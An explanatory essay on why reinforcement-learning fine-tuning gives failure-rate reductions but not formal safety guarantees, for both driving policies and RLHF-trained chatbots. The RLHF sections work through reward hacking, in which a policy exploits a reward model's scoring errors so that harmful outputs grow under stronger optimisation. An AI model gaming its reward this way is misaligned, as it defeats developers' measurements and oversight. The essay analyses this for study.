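# Safety guarantees for learned driving systems, and why reinforcement-learning fine-tuning falls short of them

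## What a safety claim promises, and how a driving model is trained

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, from watching the road to steering and braking, under conditions its makers specify. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, distinguishes these systems from driver assistance, where a human must stay fully engaged. In many automated systems, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, has learned much of the task from recordings of driving. A person who steps into the street in front of a car driven this way wants to know whether it will ever hit someone it could have avoided.

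Regulators use similar words. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids the system to cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (text as reproduced by Lexploria). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses a different standard, "unreasonable risk", meaning an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. A car can meet that standard and still hit someone it could have avoided, as long as it does so no more often than human drivers do.

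### Three kinds of answer

The most common safety claim is that a measured failure rate has fallen. A developer counts harmful behaviour, meaning actions that cause or risk injury or break a safety rule, before and after some change. Suppose that collisions fall from ten per million simulated kilometres to five. That is a real gain, but the car still collides with things. The figure also describes only the tests that the developer ran, so it puts no limit on what happens in situations that the tests left out.

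A statistical bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence, computed from observed driving or tests. If a fleet covers three million kilometres without hitting a pedestrian, its underlying rate of such collisions is below about one per million kilometres, at 95% confidence. This assumes that collisions occur independently and that future driving resembles the driving already observed. Even then, the bound permits collisions up to the limit, and a method with 95% confidence may set the limit too low one time in twenty.

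A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a specification holds in every case covered by the stated assumptions, however rare. The specification states precisely what the system must always or never do. For example, it might require the car to always keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes at full force. Harm can still occur when an assumption is false, such as when a wet road makes the brakes weaker than assumed in the proof or the sensors miss a pedestrian. It can also come from something the specification doesn't cover, such as a needlessly hard stop that causes a rear-end collision.

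A rule can be worded as a guarantee while the evidence for it is a set of tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path in the direction of driving. To check this, testers might place an object behind a curve or just past the top of a downward ramp and see whether the car stops. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for more scenarios. But the test object is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. The requirement covers all such collisions, but the tests cover a limited number of scenarios.

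### From sensors to a path

A driving system takes in camera images, often with radar and laser range measurements (lidar), along with its own speed, a route and sometimes a detailed map. The traditional design passes these through a chain of modules. Perception finds the cars and people, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can test each module separately, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes problems with how the modules work together. A perception module may do well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, and a planner that receives only a simplified summary of the scene can't use whatever the summary left out.

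Developers train every part of an end-to-end system together, from sensor data to driving, towards one final objective. Early versions mapped a front-camera image directly to a steering angle. Many current versions compute intermediate descriptions of the scene, such as a bird's-eye view or a list of lanes and vehicles, but training adjusts those descriptions to improve the plan. The policy is the function that turns what the system observes into an action or a planned path. Joint training makes failures harder to explain. Guan and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which internal component caused a failure, and that a model can learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's current motion while making little use of the cameras.

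What the policy outputs also matters for safety. A planned path is usually a series of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. Another program can compare this path with the road edge and other vehicles before the car follows it, whereas a steering command alone is hard to judge.

Many of these policies are transformers, the type of network also used in language models. A transformer first turns its input into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent one piece of the input, such as a patch of an image, a nearby car, a stretch of lane, or, in a language model, a fragment of a word. Its central operation is attention. The network computes three more lists from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get relevance scores, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes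 the weighted average of the values. If the queries, keys and values are stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and each key has length d, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where softmax turns the scores into weights. A transformer repeats this operation over many layers.

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026), a method for fine-tuning driving models, uses a network in which the token for the car itself attends separately to tokens for other road users and to tokens for parts of the map. At a crossing, a cyclist closing in from the right might get a large weight and a parked van behind the car almost none. The network computes these weights anew for each input, and nobody sets them by hand. A vision-language-action model applies the same mechanism to camera images and text, and outputs a driving action or path. Neither kind of network contains a line of code saying that the car must not hit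 a cyclist. If the car avoids cyclists, it does so because training adjusted the network's parameters to produce that behavior, so a proof has to establish what the network does on every input the proof covers.

### Learning from recorded driving

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network receives the images from each moment of a recording and predicts how the human steered. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are close to the human's steering on average. The method is appealing in large part because recordings are plentiful.

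The answers are incomplete, though. The same images may require a left or a right turn depending on the destination, so developers also feed in the route. A recording also shows only one acceptable path when there may be several. If half the drivers pass a stopped lorry on the left and half on the right, a policy that minimises its average squared distance from both will steer towards the lorry. Newer planners avoid this by producing a probability distribution over several paths and picking one.

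A harder problem appears once the car acts on its own plans. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from a position that no human driver in the recordings had been in. The policy's next answer is then a little worse, and the car moves further off. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on how far such errors can compound. If the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, and the penalty per step is at most 1, then over T steps its total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the figure would be about Tε.

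The extra factor of T arises when a policy never recovers from its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that this mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and that a policy that is lost from then on also loses the remaining T−t+1 steps. Summed over all t, the expected loss is roughly εT²/2 steps when mistakes are rare. For example, a policy might plan ten times a second and err once in 100,000 steps. Over one minute, or 600 steps, isolated mistakes would account for 0.006 lost steps on average, while the bound allows 3.6, rising to 360 over ten minutes.

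That is an upper limit, which some problems reach, but a given car may stay far below it, depending largely on whether its mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost is at most uTε if ε is measured in the situations that the policy's own driving produces. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the later cost when the expert takes over afterwards. A small drift in an empty lane adds little, but a drift across the centre line in front of a lorry can add a lot. Their training method, DAgger, therefore lets the policy drive, asks the expert what to do in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data, retrains, and repeats. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* reports that, without additional assumptions, the quadratic growth is unavoidable even for a learner that can interact in this way.

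All of this suits choices from a short list of actions, but steering angles are continuous. A policy practically never matches the human angle exactly, so counting "wrong actions" tells us very little. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two possible vehicles, each with its own expert, and recordings too sparse to show which vehicle the learner has. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own vehicle but destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both vehicles stable, but it would not imitate either expert.

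The core of that construction is a two-dimensional linear system, which is much simpler than a car in traffic, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Simchowitz and colleagues find that a policy can avoid the result by committing to several actions at a time, or by generating its actions with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. Recordings that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise concludes from the proof that a different learning procedure can't remove the problem, so developers should change the data or how the policy executes its actions. Some driving developers had already changed their data by adding artificially displaced positions, so that the policy would learn to recover from them.

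### Fine-tuning, and how to test the result

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from recordings. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a program scores the results. This score, called the reward, is a number that stands in for what the designers want, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Because the policy practises in situations that its own driving produces, it can learn to recover from its errors. One example of a reward is the one used by Da Col and colleagues, which adds progress along the route and subtracts a fixed penalty for each step in a collision or off the road. But a reward of this form penalises collisions without prohibiting them. Guan and colleagues add that reinforcement-learning fine-tuning can improve benchmark scores by fitting the policy to the benchmark's thresholds.

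Whether a remaining fault is noticed depends on the test. Open-loop evaluation scores plans against a fixed recording. If a policy's plans drift 20 cm to the right every second, each new frame in an open-loop test puts the car back where the human had it, so the error stays small however long the recording runs. In closed-loop evaluation, the plans move the car and change what it encounters next, so the same policy scrapes parked cars within seconds. Open-loop evaluation can also give a safe path a low score because the human took a different one. In simulated closed-loop tests, however, the rendered images and simulated drivers may differ from real ones. Some benchmarks take an intermediate approach and check planned paths for collisions in real recordings, where the other road users don't react to the car.

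Any result also holds for some set of conditions. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The online vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system meant only for access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers to show that the vehicle drives safely inside its domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then either hands over to a human or brings itself to a safe state.

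Distribution shift means conditions unlike the training data, and it can occur well inside the system's domain. For example, the domain may include heavy rain at night even though the training recordings contain hardly any. The car's own drift, described above, is also distribution shift, even on a familiar street on a sunny day. Distribution shift can cause harm even when nothing has malfunctioned. The European Commission classes such hazards, including a missed detection in fog, under "operational safety", separately from hazards caused by malfunctions.

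### Rare samples and rare situations

Suppose that two cars each fail to brake for a pedestrian once in a million encounters. Car A picks its path at random from a probability distribution, and in every encounter it has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a path through the pedestrian. Guan and colleagues note that planners that generate several candidate paths carry this risk, because some candidates look plausible but are unsafe, and ranking them is hard. Car B fails only when a person is lying on the road after a fall. This happens in one encounter in a million, and Car B drives on every time.

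P(s) is the share of encounters that are of type s, and p(s) is the probability that the policy acts badly in one of them. The failure rate is the sum of P(s)·p(s) over all types. Car A has p = 1/1,000,000 for every type. Car B has p = 1 for one type with P = 1/1,000,000, and p = 0 for the rest. Both cars have a failure rate of 1/1,000,000, so counting failures alone can't distinguish them.

If engineers replay the failure, Car A will almost certainly brake this time, but Car B will hit the person again. Making the policy always take its most probable path, instead of drawing one at random, fixes Car A but not Car B. If both cars move to a district where people lie on the road a hundred times as often, Car A's failure rate stays the same, while Car B's rises to about one in ten thousand and a statistical bound from the old district no longer applies to it. Every other car that runs Car B's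 network has the same fault.

Fine-tuning faces a different obstacle in each car. Car A produces the bad path so rarely that there is seldom anything to penalise. Car B is penalised only if the simulator includes a fallen person, and even then the reward can reinforce braking only if the policy sometimes brakes during training.

Real failures often lie somewhere between the two. No two camera images are identical, and a policy might miss a pedestrian in one encounter out of three when the sun is low. Average scores are a poor guide to where a system falls on this range. Guan and colleagues cite a benchmark that tests driving models on two versions of a scene, one with shifted conditions. Strong models can do much worse on the shifted version without this showing in their overall driving score.

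## Human-feedback training of a language model: why harmful outputs become rare but remain

A chatbot resembles Car A, which had the same one-in-a-million chance of picking a bad path in every encounter. A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same question can get a good answer one time and a harmful answer another time. Here, "harmful" means forbidden by the developer's safety policy.

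The standard way to make harmful answers rarer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes the language model using a reward from a model of human preferences. The policy that perfect RLHF training would produce has an exact formula, so we can calculate how much harm that policy would still do.

### Preferences, reward model, update

Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, that can already write fluent text and follow instructions. π_ref writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better answer in each pair. If the prompt asks for help with something illegal, the person would normally pick a refusal over an answer that helps.

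These choices train a reward model, a separate network that turns a prompt x and an answer y into a score r(x,y). Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))).

The reward model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, using only the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model can then score millions of new answers without anyone reading them.

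The last step trains a policy π, which starts as a copy of π_ref. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. Common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a prediction from another network, while group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

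A high score can't be the only goal, because the policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, and would lose fluency and variety on the way. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x)·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), summed over all answers y.

This is the average, over the answers that π gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. If π keeps only the answers that made up half of π_ref's probability and doubles each of them, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The full objective for a prompt x is

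(average of r(x,y) when π writes y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A small β lets the policy chase reward further from its starting point.

### What the best possible policy leaves

To find the policy that maximises this objective, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z. If we put this in place of r in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and what remains is

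β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Perfect training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers to some prompt are harmful, and each scores 1 below the good ones. The ratio of harmful to good answers starts at 1 to 9, and training multiplies it by exp(−1/β). At β = 0.2 the factor is exp(−5), or 0.0067, which leaves about 750 harmful answers in a million. At β = 0.1 it is exp(−10), which leaves about 5 in a million.

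The optimum keeps some harmful answers, even though removing them all would raise the KL divergence only slightly, from 0.101 at β = 0.2 to log(1/0.9), or 0.105. As the probability of harmful answers approaches zero, adding a little back reduces the KL penalty at a rate that grows without limit, while the reward lost stays at 1 per unit of probability. A policy therefore always does slightly better on this objective by keeping a small probability of harmful answers than by removing them all.

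Average reward is also a very poor indicator of how many harmful answers remain. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 removes more than 99% of the remaining harmful answers but raises the average reward by only 0.0007, which a developer watching that average during training would hardly notice.

### When the reward model is wrong

So far we have assumed a perfect reward model, so a smaller β could make harmful answers as rare as we liked. Now suppose the reward model gives 1% of the harmful answers the same score as the good ones. Before training, these wrongly scored answers make up 0.1% of all answers, and the good ones make up 90%. Training multiplies both shares by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Reducing β makes the correctly scored harmful answers vanish, but the total harmful share only approaches 0.1/90.1, or about 0.11%, however small β is.

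In a worse case, the reward model gives this 1% a higher score than the good answers, say by half a point. The table shows the number of harmful answers per million under the optimal policy in each case.

| β | No scoring errors | 1% of harmful answers scored as good | 1% of harmful answers scored 0.5 above good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14,800 | 15,700 | 17,600 |
| 0.2 | 750 | 1,850 | 14,100 |
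| 0.1 | 5 | 1,115 | 142,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 1,110 | 961,000 |

In the last column, stronger optimisation slightly reduces the share of harmful answers at first, then raises it sharply. At β = 0.1, the share is 14%, which is higher than before training. The policy has learned to exploit the mistake, a failure known as reward hacking.

A developer would want to rule this out by testing the reward model. Lukas and five co-authors give a mathematical result on how accurate the model would have to be in their paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, which they summarise in a post on the forum LessWrong. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

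If the data give every prompt-answer pair some positive probability, a small enough ε always makes the data safe. The sufficient condition that Lukas reports requires ε, as a share of the reward's range, to be below roughly 0.7·L times the probability of the rarest pair, and this bound is tight up to a factor of √2. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. The rarest of them therefore has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁴, and nobody will ever train or test a reward model to the accuracy this requires.

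If the developer instead fixes the limit ε on the reward model's average error in advance, the training data is unsafe whenever one bad way of answering makes up less than ε of it. The reward model can overrate those answers while its average error stays within the limit. If there are at least 1/ε bad ways of answering that don't overlap, no training distribution is safe. At ε = 1%, a hundred are enough, because they can't each make up more than 1% of the data.

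The KL penalty does not restore the guarantee. Lukas et al. prove a version of the result for RLHF with the penalty included, and the formula for π* shows why it holds. A harmful answer with starting probability p becomes as likely as all the good answers together once its score exceeds theirs by about β·log(1/p). For a one-in-a-billion answer and β = 0.1, that is only 2.1 points. An error of this size on such a rare answer adds about two billionths of a point to the reward model's average error.

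This worst-case analysis shows that a bad reward model could pass the test, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one. The post notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and it describes the results as weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. The proofs also assume a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. In practice, an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost never come up during training, so a real policy might never find the reward model's mistake, but that possibility doesn't guarantee safety.

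### How close real training comes to the optimum

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much reward any policy can gain for a given KL divergence. They prove that the optimal policy's gain in average reward is exactly

β·(KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)).

In the example at β = 0.2, the two divergences are 0.101 and 0.395, so the gain is 0.2 × (0.101 + 0.395), or about 0.099. That matches the direct calculation, in which harmful answers fall from 10% to 0.075% and each one avoided is worth 1 point. Earlier work described the gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence, but that is only an upper bound.

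The formula requires the optimal policy, which nobody has. But the gain can also be written as a covariance that depends only on the reference model and the reward, so a developer can estimate it before training by sampling answers and scoring them. Around a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though small values of β need more.

They then compared real methods with this limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model and answering safety-related prompts with a seven-billion-parameter one. PPO and GRPO reached only a fraction of the possible gain at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. A much simpler method, best-of-N, came close to the limit throughout. It draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score, so each reply takes N times as much computation.

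The limit concerns the average score that the reward model gives, so a model can be close to it without being close to harmless. In the example without scoring errors, best-of-N returns a harmful answer only if all N are harmful, so six draws reduce the rate to one in a million. If the reward model scores 1% of the harmful answers as good, best-of-N with random tie-breaking ends at the same 0.11% as RLHF, and a better optimiser would reach that rate sooner but not lower it. If the reward model instead scores that 1% half a point above the good answers, best-of-N with 5,000 draws returns one of them 99% of the time.

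Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in general form. The loss from training on an imperfect reward depends on exp(error/β), so the same error matters exponentially more as β shrinks. They also prove that averaging n reward models brings the result closer to that of a perfect reward, at a rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, and they leave systematic errors to future work. Reward models trained on the same comparisons could easily share systematic errors, which averaging would not remove.

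### Training directly against bad outputs

Even when the reward model scores harmful answers correctly, some remain because, as with Car A's bad path, ordinary reinforcement learning directly penalises only what the policy produces. If one answer in a million is harmful, a run that draws 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy called RePULSe in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. RePULSe trains a second language model to produce the answers that the policy should stop giving. The second model's target distribution is proportional to π(y|x)·exp(−c·r(x,y)), where c is a positive constant. This is the formula for π* with the sign of the reward reversed, so it favours low-scoring answers that the current policy might still give, and it changes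 as the policy changes. Each training step combines the usual reward update with one that lowers the probability of the bad answers the second model has found.

The researchers first tried this on a toy problem, with the small model DistilGPT2, a single prompt, and answers of at most two tokens. An answer counted as bad if it contained any word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Because the answers were so short, the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of a bad answer. Under the standard methods, that probability dropped quickly and then hardly moved. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, at nearly the same average reward.

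The larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial:

- One used a model with 135 million parameters and answers of up to 20 tokens, with a KL weight of 0.2. An answer was bad if the reward model scored it below −5, on a scale from about −7 to 7. The test drew five answers to each of 10,000 new prompts, and the researchers repeated the whole training ten times.
- The other used a model with one billion parameters and answers of up to 100 tokens, with a KL weight of 2. The threshold was −7 on a scale from about −10 to 10, with four answers to each of 2,500 new prompts and five training runs.

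In both, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of bad answers, although in the smaller model this held only where bad answers were already fairly rare. An automated attack on ten prompts also succeeded less often. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so for a fair comparison it got half as many policy updates as the other methods.

I find the idea convincing up to a point, but the evidence is modest. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to settle, RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model that starts out with very few bad outputs may give the second model little to learn from. Large commercial models start out this way. The test also has limited resolution. Even if none of 50,000 test answers had been bad, this would only show that the rate was below about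 60 in a million, at 95% confidence and assuming independent samples.

For a safety claim, RePULSe's biggest limitation is that the same reward model defines "bad" in training and in the larger tests. If the model scores a harmful answer as good, training does not target that answer and the tests do not count it. RePULSe therefore addresses the shortage of samples but does not lower the floor that scoring errors set on the rate of harmful outputs.

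### Measured remainders

Developers of large commercial models publish test results in documents called system cards. One test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scores a single response to a single request, including requests that clearly violate its usage policy. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of these violating requests, with a margin of 0.29 points, in English only.

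*Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that 97.84% of the model's responses were harmless, so about 2.2% were not. The harmless rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. The 2025 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable because the tests had changed, including the addition of a category for illegal and controlled substances.

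Newer models haven't always done better. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

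The 2.2% rate of harmful responses applies to policy-violating requests, not all conversations. If one request in a thousand violated policy, the model would give about 22 harmful responses per million requests. The figure describes a finished model, so it doesn't show how much RLHF contributed or whether scoring errors caused the remaining harmful responses.

Developers can also put a filter around the trained model. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, a preprint from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested filters that may query the model up to 64 times per prompt before choosing an answer. The prompts were deliberately adversarial. The most effective of the three filters in their main results reduced the harmful rate as follows:

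| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rate levels off above zero. That is a fair description of the smallest model but doubtful for the largest, whose rate was still falling at the end. Between 1 and 16 queries, each fourfold increase cut the rate by about 29% on average, and the last one cut it by 25%. If every further fourfold increase also cut the rate by a quarter, it would slowly approach zero.

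The measurements are also rough. The filters and the harm labels both rely on keyword rules, nobody checked the labels by hand, and the preprint doesn't give the number of prompts. Some answers labeled harmful may be harmless but contain a flagged keyword. Where the floor is real, it may exist because the model answers certain prompts harmfully every time, so a filter that draws 64 answers has no harmless one to choose. The system would then be failing the way Car B does, even though it looks like Car A at first.

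### Why "not zero" proves little

The preprint also offers a theoretical argument. Its first step is that fine-tuning that multiplies probabilities by positive factors can't turn a positive probability into zero, so any harmful answer that was possible before remains possible. This step is correct, and the formula for π* has the same property.

But this is a weak result. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which gives only positive numbers, so every possible sequence of tokens has a positive probability, including answers that have nothing to do with the question. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ will never occur in practice. The program that draws the tokens can also exclude unlikely ones, which gives many answers a probability of exactly zero.

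The other steps are meant to show that filters can't remove the remaining harmful outputs. Their central claim is that for any fixed number of queries, every filter leaves at least some constant rate of harm. This can hold only for filters that must return one of the model's own answers, because a filter that replaces every answer with "I can't help with that" has a harmful rate of zero and needs no queries, although it makes the chatbot useless. The lower bound for one class of filters is of order d/m, where m is the number of queries and d measures the complexity of the harmful set, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of queries increases. The proofs are only sketches, and the sketch for this bound gives an error of order m/d where the theorem has d/m. Dutt and colleagues say that their measured floors aren't definitive lower bounds.

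The useful questions are how often the model still produces harmful outputs after training and whether anyone can put an upper limit on that rate. Even a low rate matters at high volume, because one harmful answer per million requests adds up to a thousand over a billion requests.

Using the formula for π* to calculate an upper limit on the probability of harmful outputs would require knowing how the reward model scores the harmful answers it gets wrong, and if developers knew which those were, they would correct them. Testing gives a statistical bound for prompts like those in the test. An exact calculation is possible when harm has a precise definition and the answers are short enough to enumerate, as in the two-token experiment with the list of swear words. Enumeration is already infeasible at 20 tokens, and no word list captures what makes an answer harmful. RLHF can therefore make harmful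 outputs very rare, but I know of no method that turns this into a guarantee for an actual chatbot.

### What carries over to driving

If developers fine-tune a driving policy with the same objective, x becomes the traffic scene, y the planned path, and π_ref the policy learned from recordings. The derivation stays the same. A reward program that omits some type of collision creates a floor in the same way as a reward model that scores an answer incorrectly. Rare disasters also have just as little effect on the average reward.

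These percentages don't apply directly to a car, because a car usually executes one chosen plan. If it always takes the most probable path, a 0.1% probability of driving on causes no harm, but a 60% probability means that it drives on every time, like Car B. The risk therefore depends mostly on which scenes the car meets, and the formula for π* doesn't account for how common the bad ones are. The formula also treats each scene separately, as if the network had been trained on that exact scene, whereas a real network has to generalise from the scenes in its training.

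The standard analysis of RLHF also treats a whole answer as a single action that does not affect later prompts, so it leaves out how errors compound when a car acts on its own plans.

Driving is easier in one respect, because engineers can use geometry to specify precisely whether a car has hit a pedestrian, and nobody has managed to specify harmful text that precisely. But a chatbot can always refuse to answer, while a car at 100 km/h has no equally safe way to decline, since stopping in a motorway lane can itself cause a crash.

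## Reinforcement learning on driving models: what it halves and what it leaves

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, which makes chatbots less harmful, also improves driving models. In 2024, researchers at Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the United States, used it on models that simulate how road users behave. Developers now also apply it to large models that plan a car's path from camera images. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model of the same name with about five billion parameters, built on a general-purpose model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

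In simulation, reinforcement learning halved the share of drives in which this car left the road, from 24% to 12%. But the share in which it came too close to another road user through its own fault fell only from 12% to 11%. The way the training works partly explains this difference.

### Eight paths per scene

Qwen-Drive-1.0 has two main parts for driving. A vision-language model reads images from three forward-facing cameras, along with the route instruction and the car's recent motion, and can write a short text about what matters in the scene. A second network, the planner, uses the first network's internal results to produce a path of 50 points covering the next five seconds. The planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path in ten steps.

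The researchers first trained the planner to imitate about 2.8 million samples of recorded driving. They then ran reinforcement learning on 30,479 scenes, changing only the planner. Each scene goes through four steps.

The planner samples eight paths from the same starting noise. These would normally differ only because of differences in the text the first network writes, so the training program adds random disturbances in the last three refinement steps. Each disturbance bends or stretches the whole path smoothly, moving a typical point by about 1.7 m along the road and 0.26 m sideways.

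**Scoring.** The reward depends on which dataset the scene comes from:

- For 15,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from real recordings, a program simulates the car following the path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program combines progress, time to collision and comfort into one number, then multiplies it by a factor for avoiding collisions and another for staying on the drivable area. Failing on either factor can reduce the score to zero.
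- For 479 unusual scenes from a Waymo dataset, people have rated several example paths, and the new path gets the rating of the closest example that matches it.
- For 15,000 scenes from a dataset by the chipmaker Nvidia, the reward measures only how close the path is to the one that the human drove.

The first two rewards also include a term for closeness to the human's path. In the NAVSIM scenes, the full reward is

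R = score + 0.4 − 0.2·D,

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and D is the average distance from the human's path in metres. A collision can therefore cost at most as much reward as an extra 5 m of average distance. This is a price on collisions, as in the rewards described earlier, and just over half of the training scenes have no explicit collision score at all.

**Comparison.** The program compares each path with the other seven by computing its group-relative advantage:

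A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

If seven paths each get a reward of 0.9 and the eighth hits a cyclist and gets 0, the mean reward is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The eighth path therefore has an advantage of −2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of +0.38.

Now suppose that the eighth path is only a little slow and gets a reward of 0.89. Its advantage is again −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. In practice, the other seven rewards would also differ slightly, so the collision would get a more negative advantage than the small delay. But in a group of eight, no advantage can be below −√7, or about −2.65, however bad the path is.

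**Update.** Training adjusts the planner so that the disturbances behind paths with a positive advantage become more likely and those behind paths with a negative advantage become less likely. The quantity it minimises is the average, over the eight paths and the three disturbed steps, of

−w·A·log π(disturbed step | step before it),

where π is the probability under the current planner. The weight w is 1 for the last refinement step, 0.6 for the one before it and 0.36 for the first of the three. The program then discards the eight paths and draws new ones from the updated planner.

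The central idea of GRPO, which the previous section introduced for chatbots, is to compare rewards within a group. If all members of a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group produces no update.

### No KL penalty

The printed loss has no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimal chatbot policy doesn't apply. This objective doesn't reward the planner for keeping a small probability of bad paths. But errors and omissions in the reward still matter just as much.

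Several other choices keep the planner near its starting policy. The vision-language model is frozen, the disturbances are small and come late in the refinement, and a correction pulls disturbed paths back towards what the planner would have produced. The distance term in the reward also keeps the paths near human driving, which is not the same as keeping them near the starting policy.

When Zhou and colleagues removed that distance term from the NAVSIM and Waymo rewards, the score from the human-rating formula on the Waymo scenes rose from 8.45 to 8.68 out of 10, but the average distance from the human's path over five seconds also rose, from 1.27 m to 2.24 m. These scenes were used in training, so the test shows how strongly the term constrains the planner but not whether the resulting driving is safer.

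### Fewer road departures, less progress

The closed-loop test used AlpaSim, an Nvidia simulator that reconstructs real recordings and renders new camera images when the car deviates from the recorded path. The researchers ran 916 scenarios with the model before and after reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road rate | 24% | 12% |
| Close encounters, at fault | 12% | 11% |
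| Close encounters, all | 38% | 41% |
| Progress | 54% | 48% |
| AlpaSim score, at fault | 0.27 | 0.37 |
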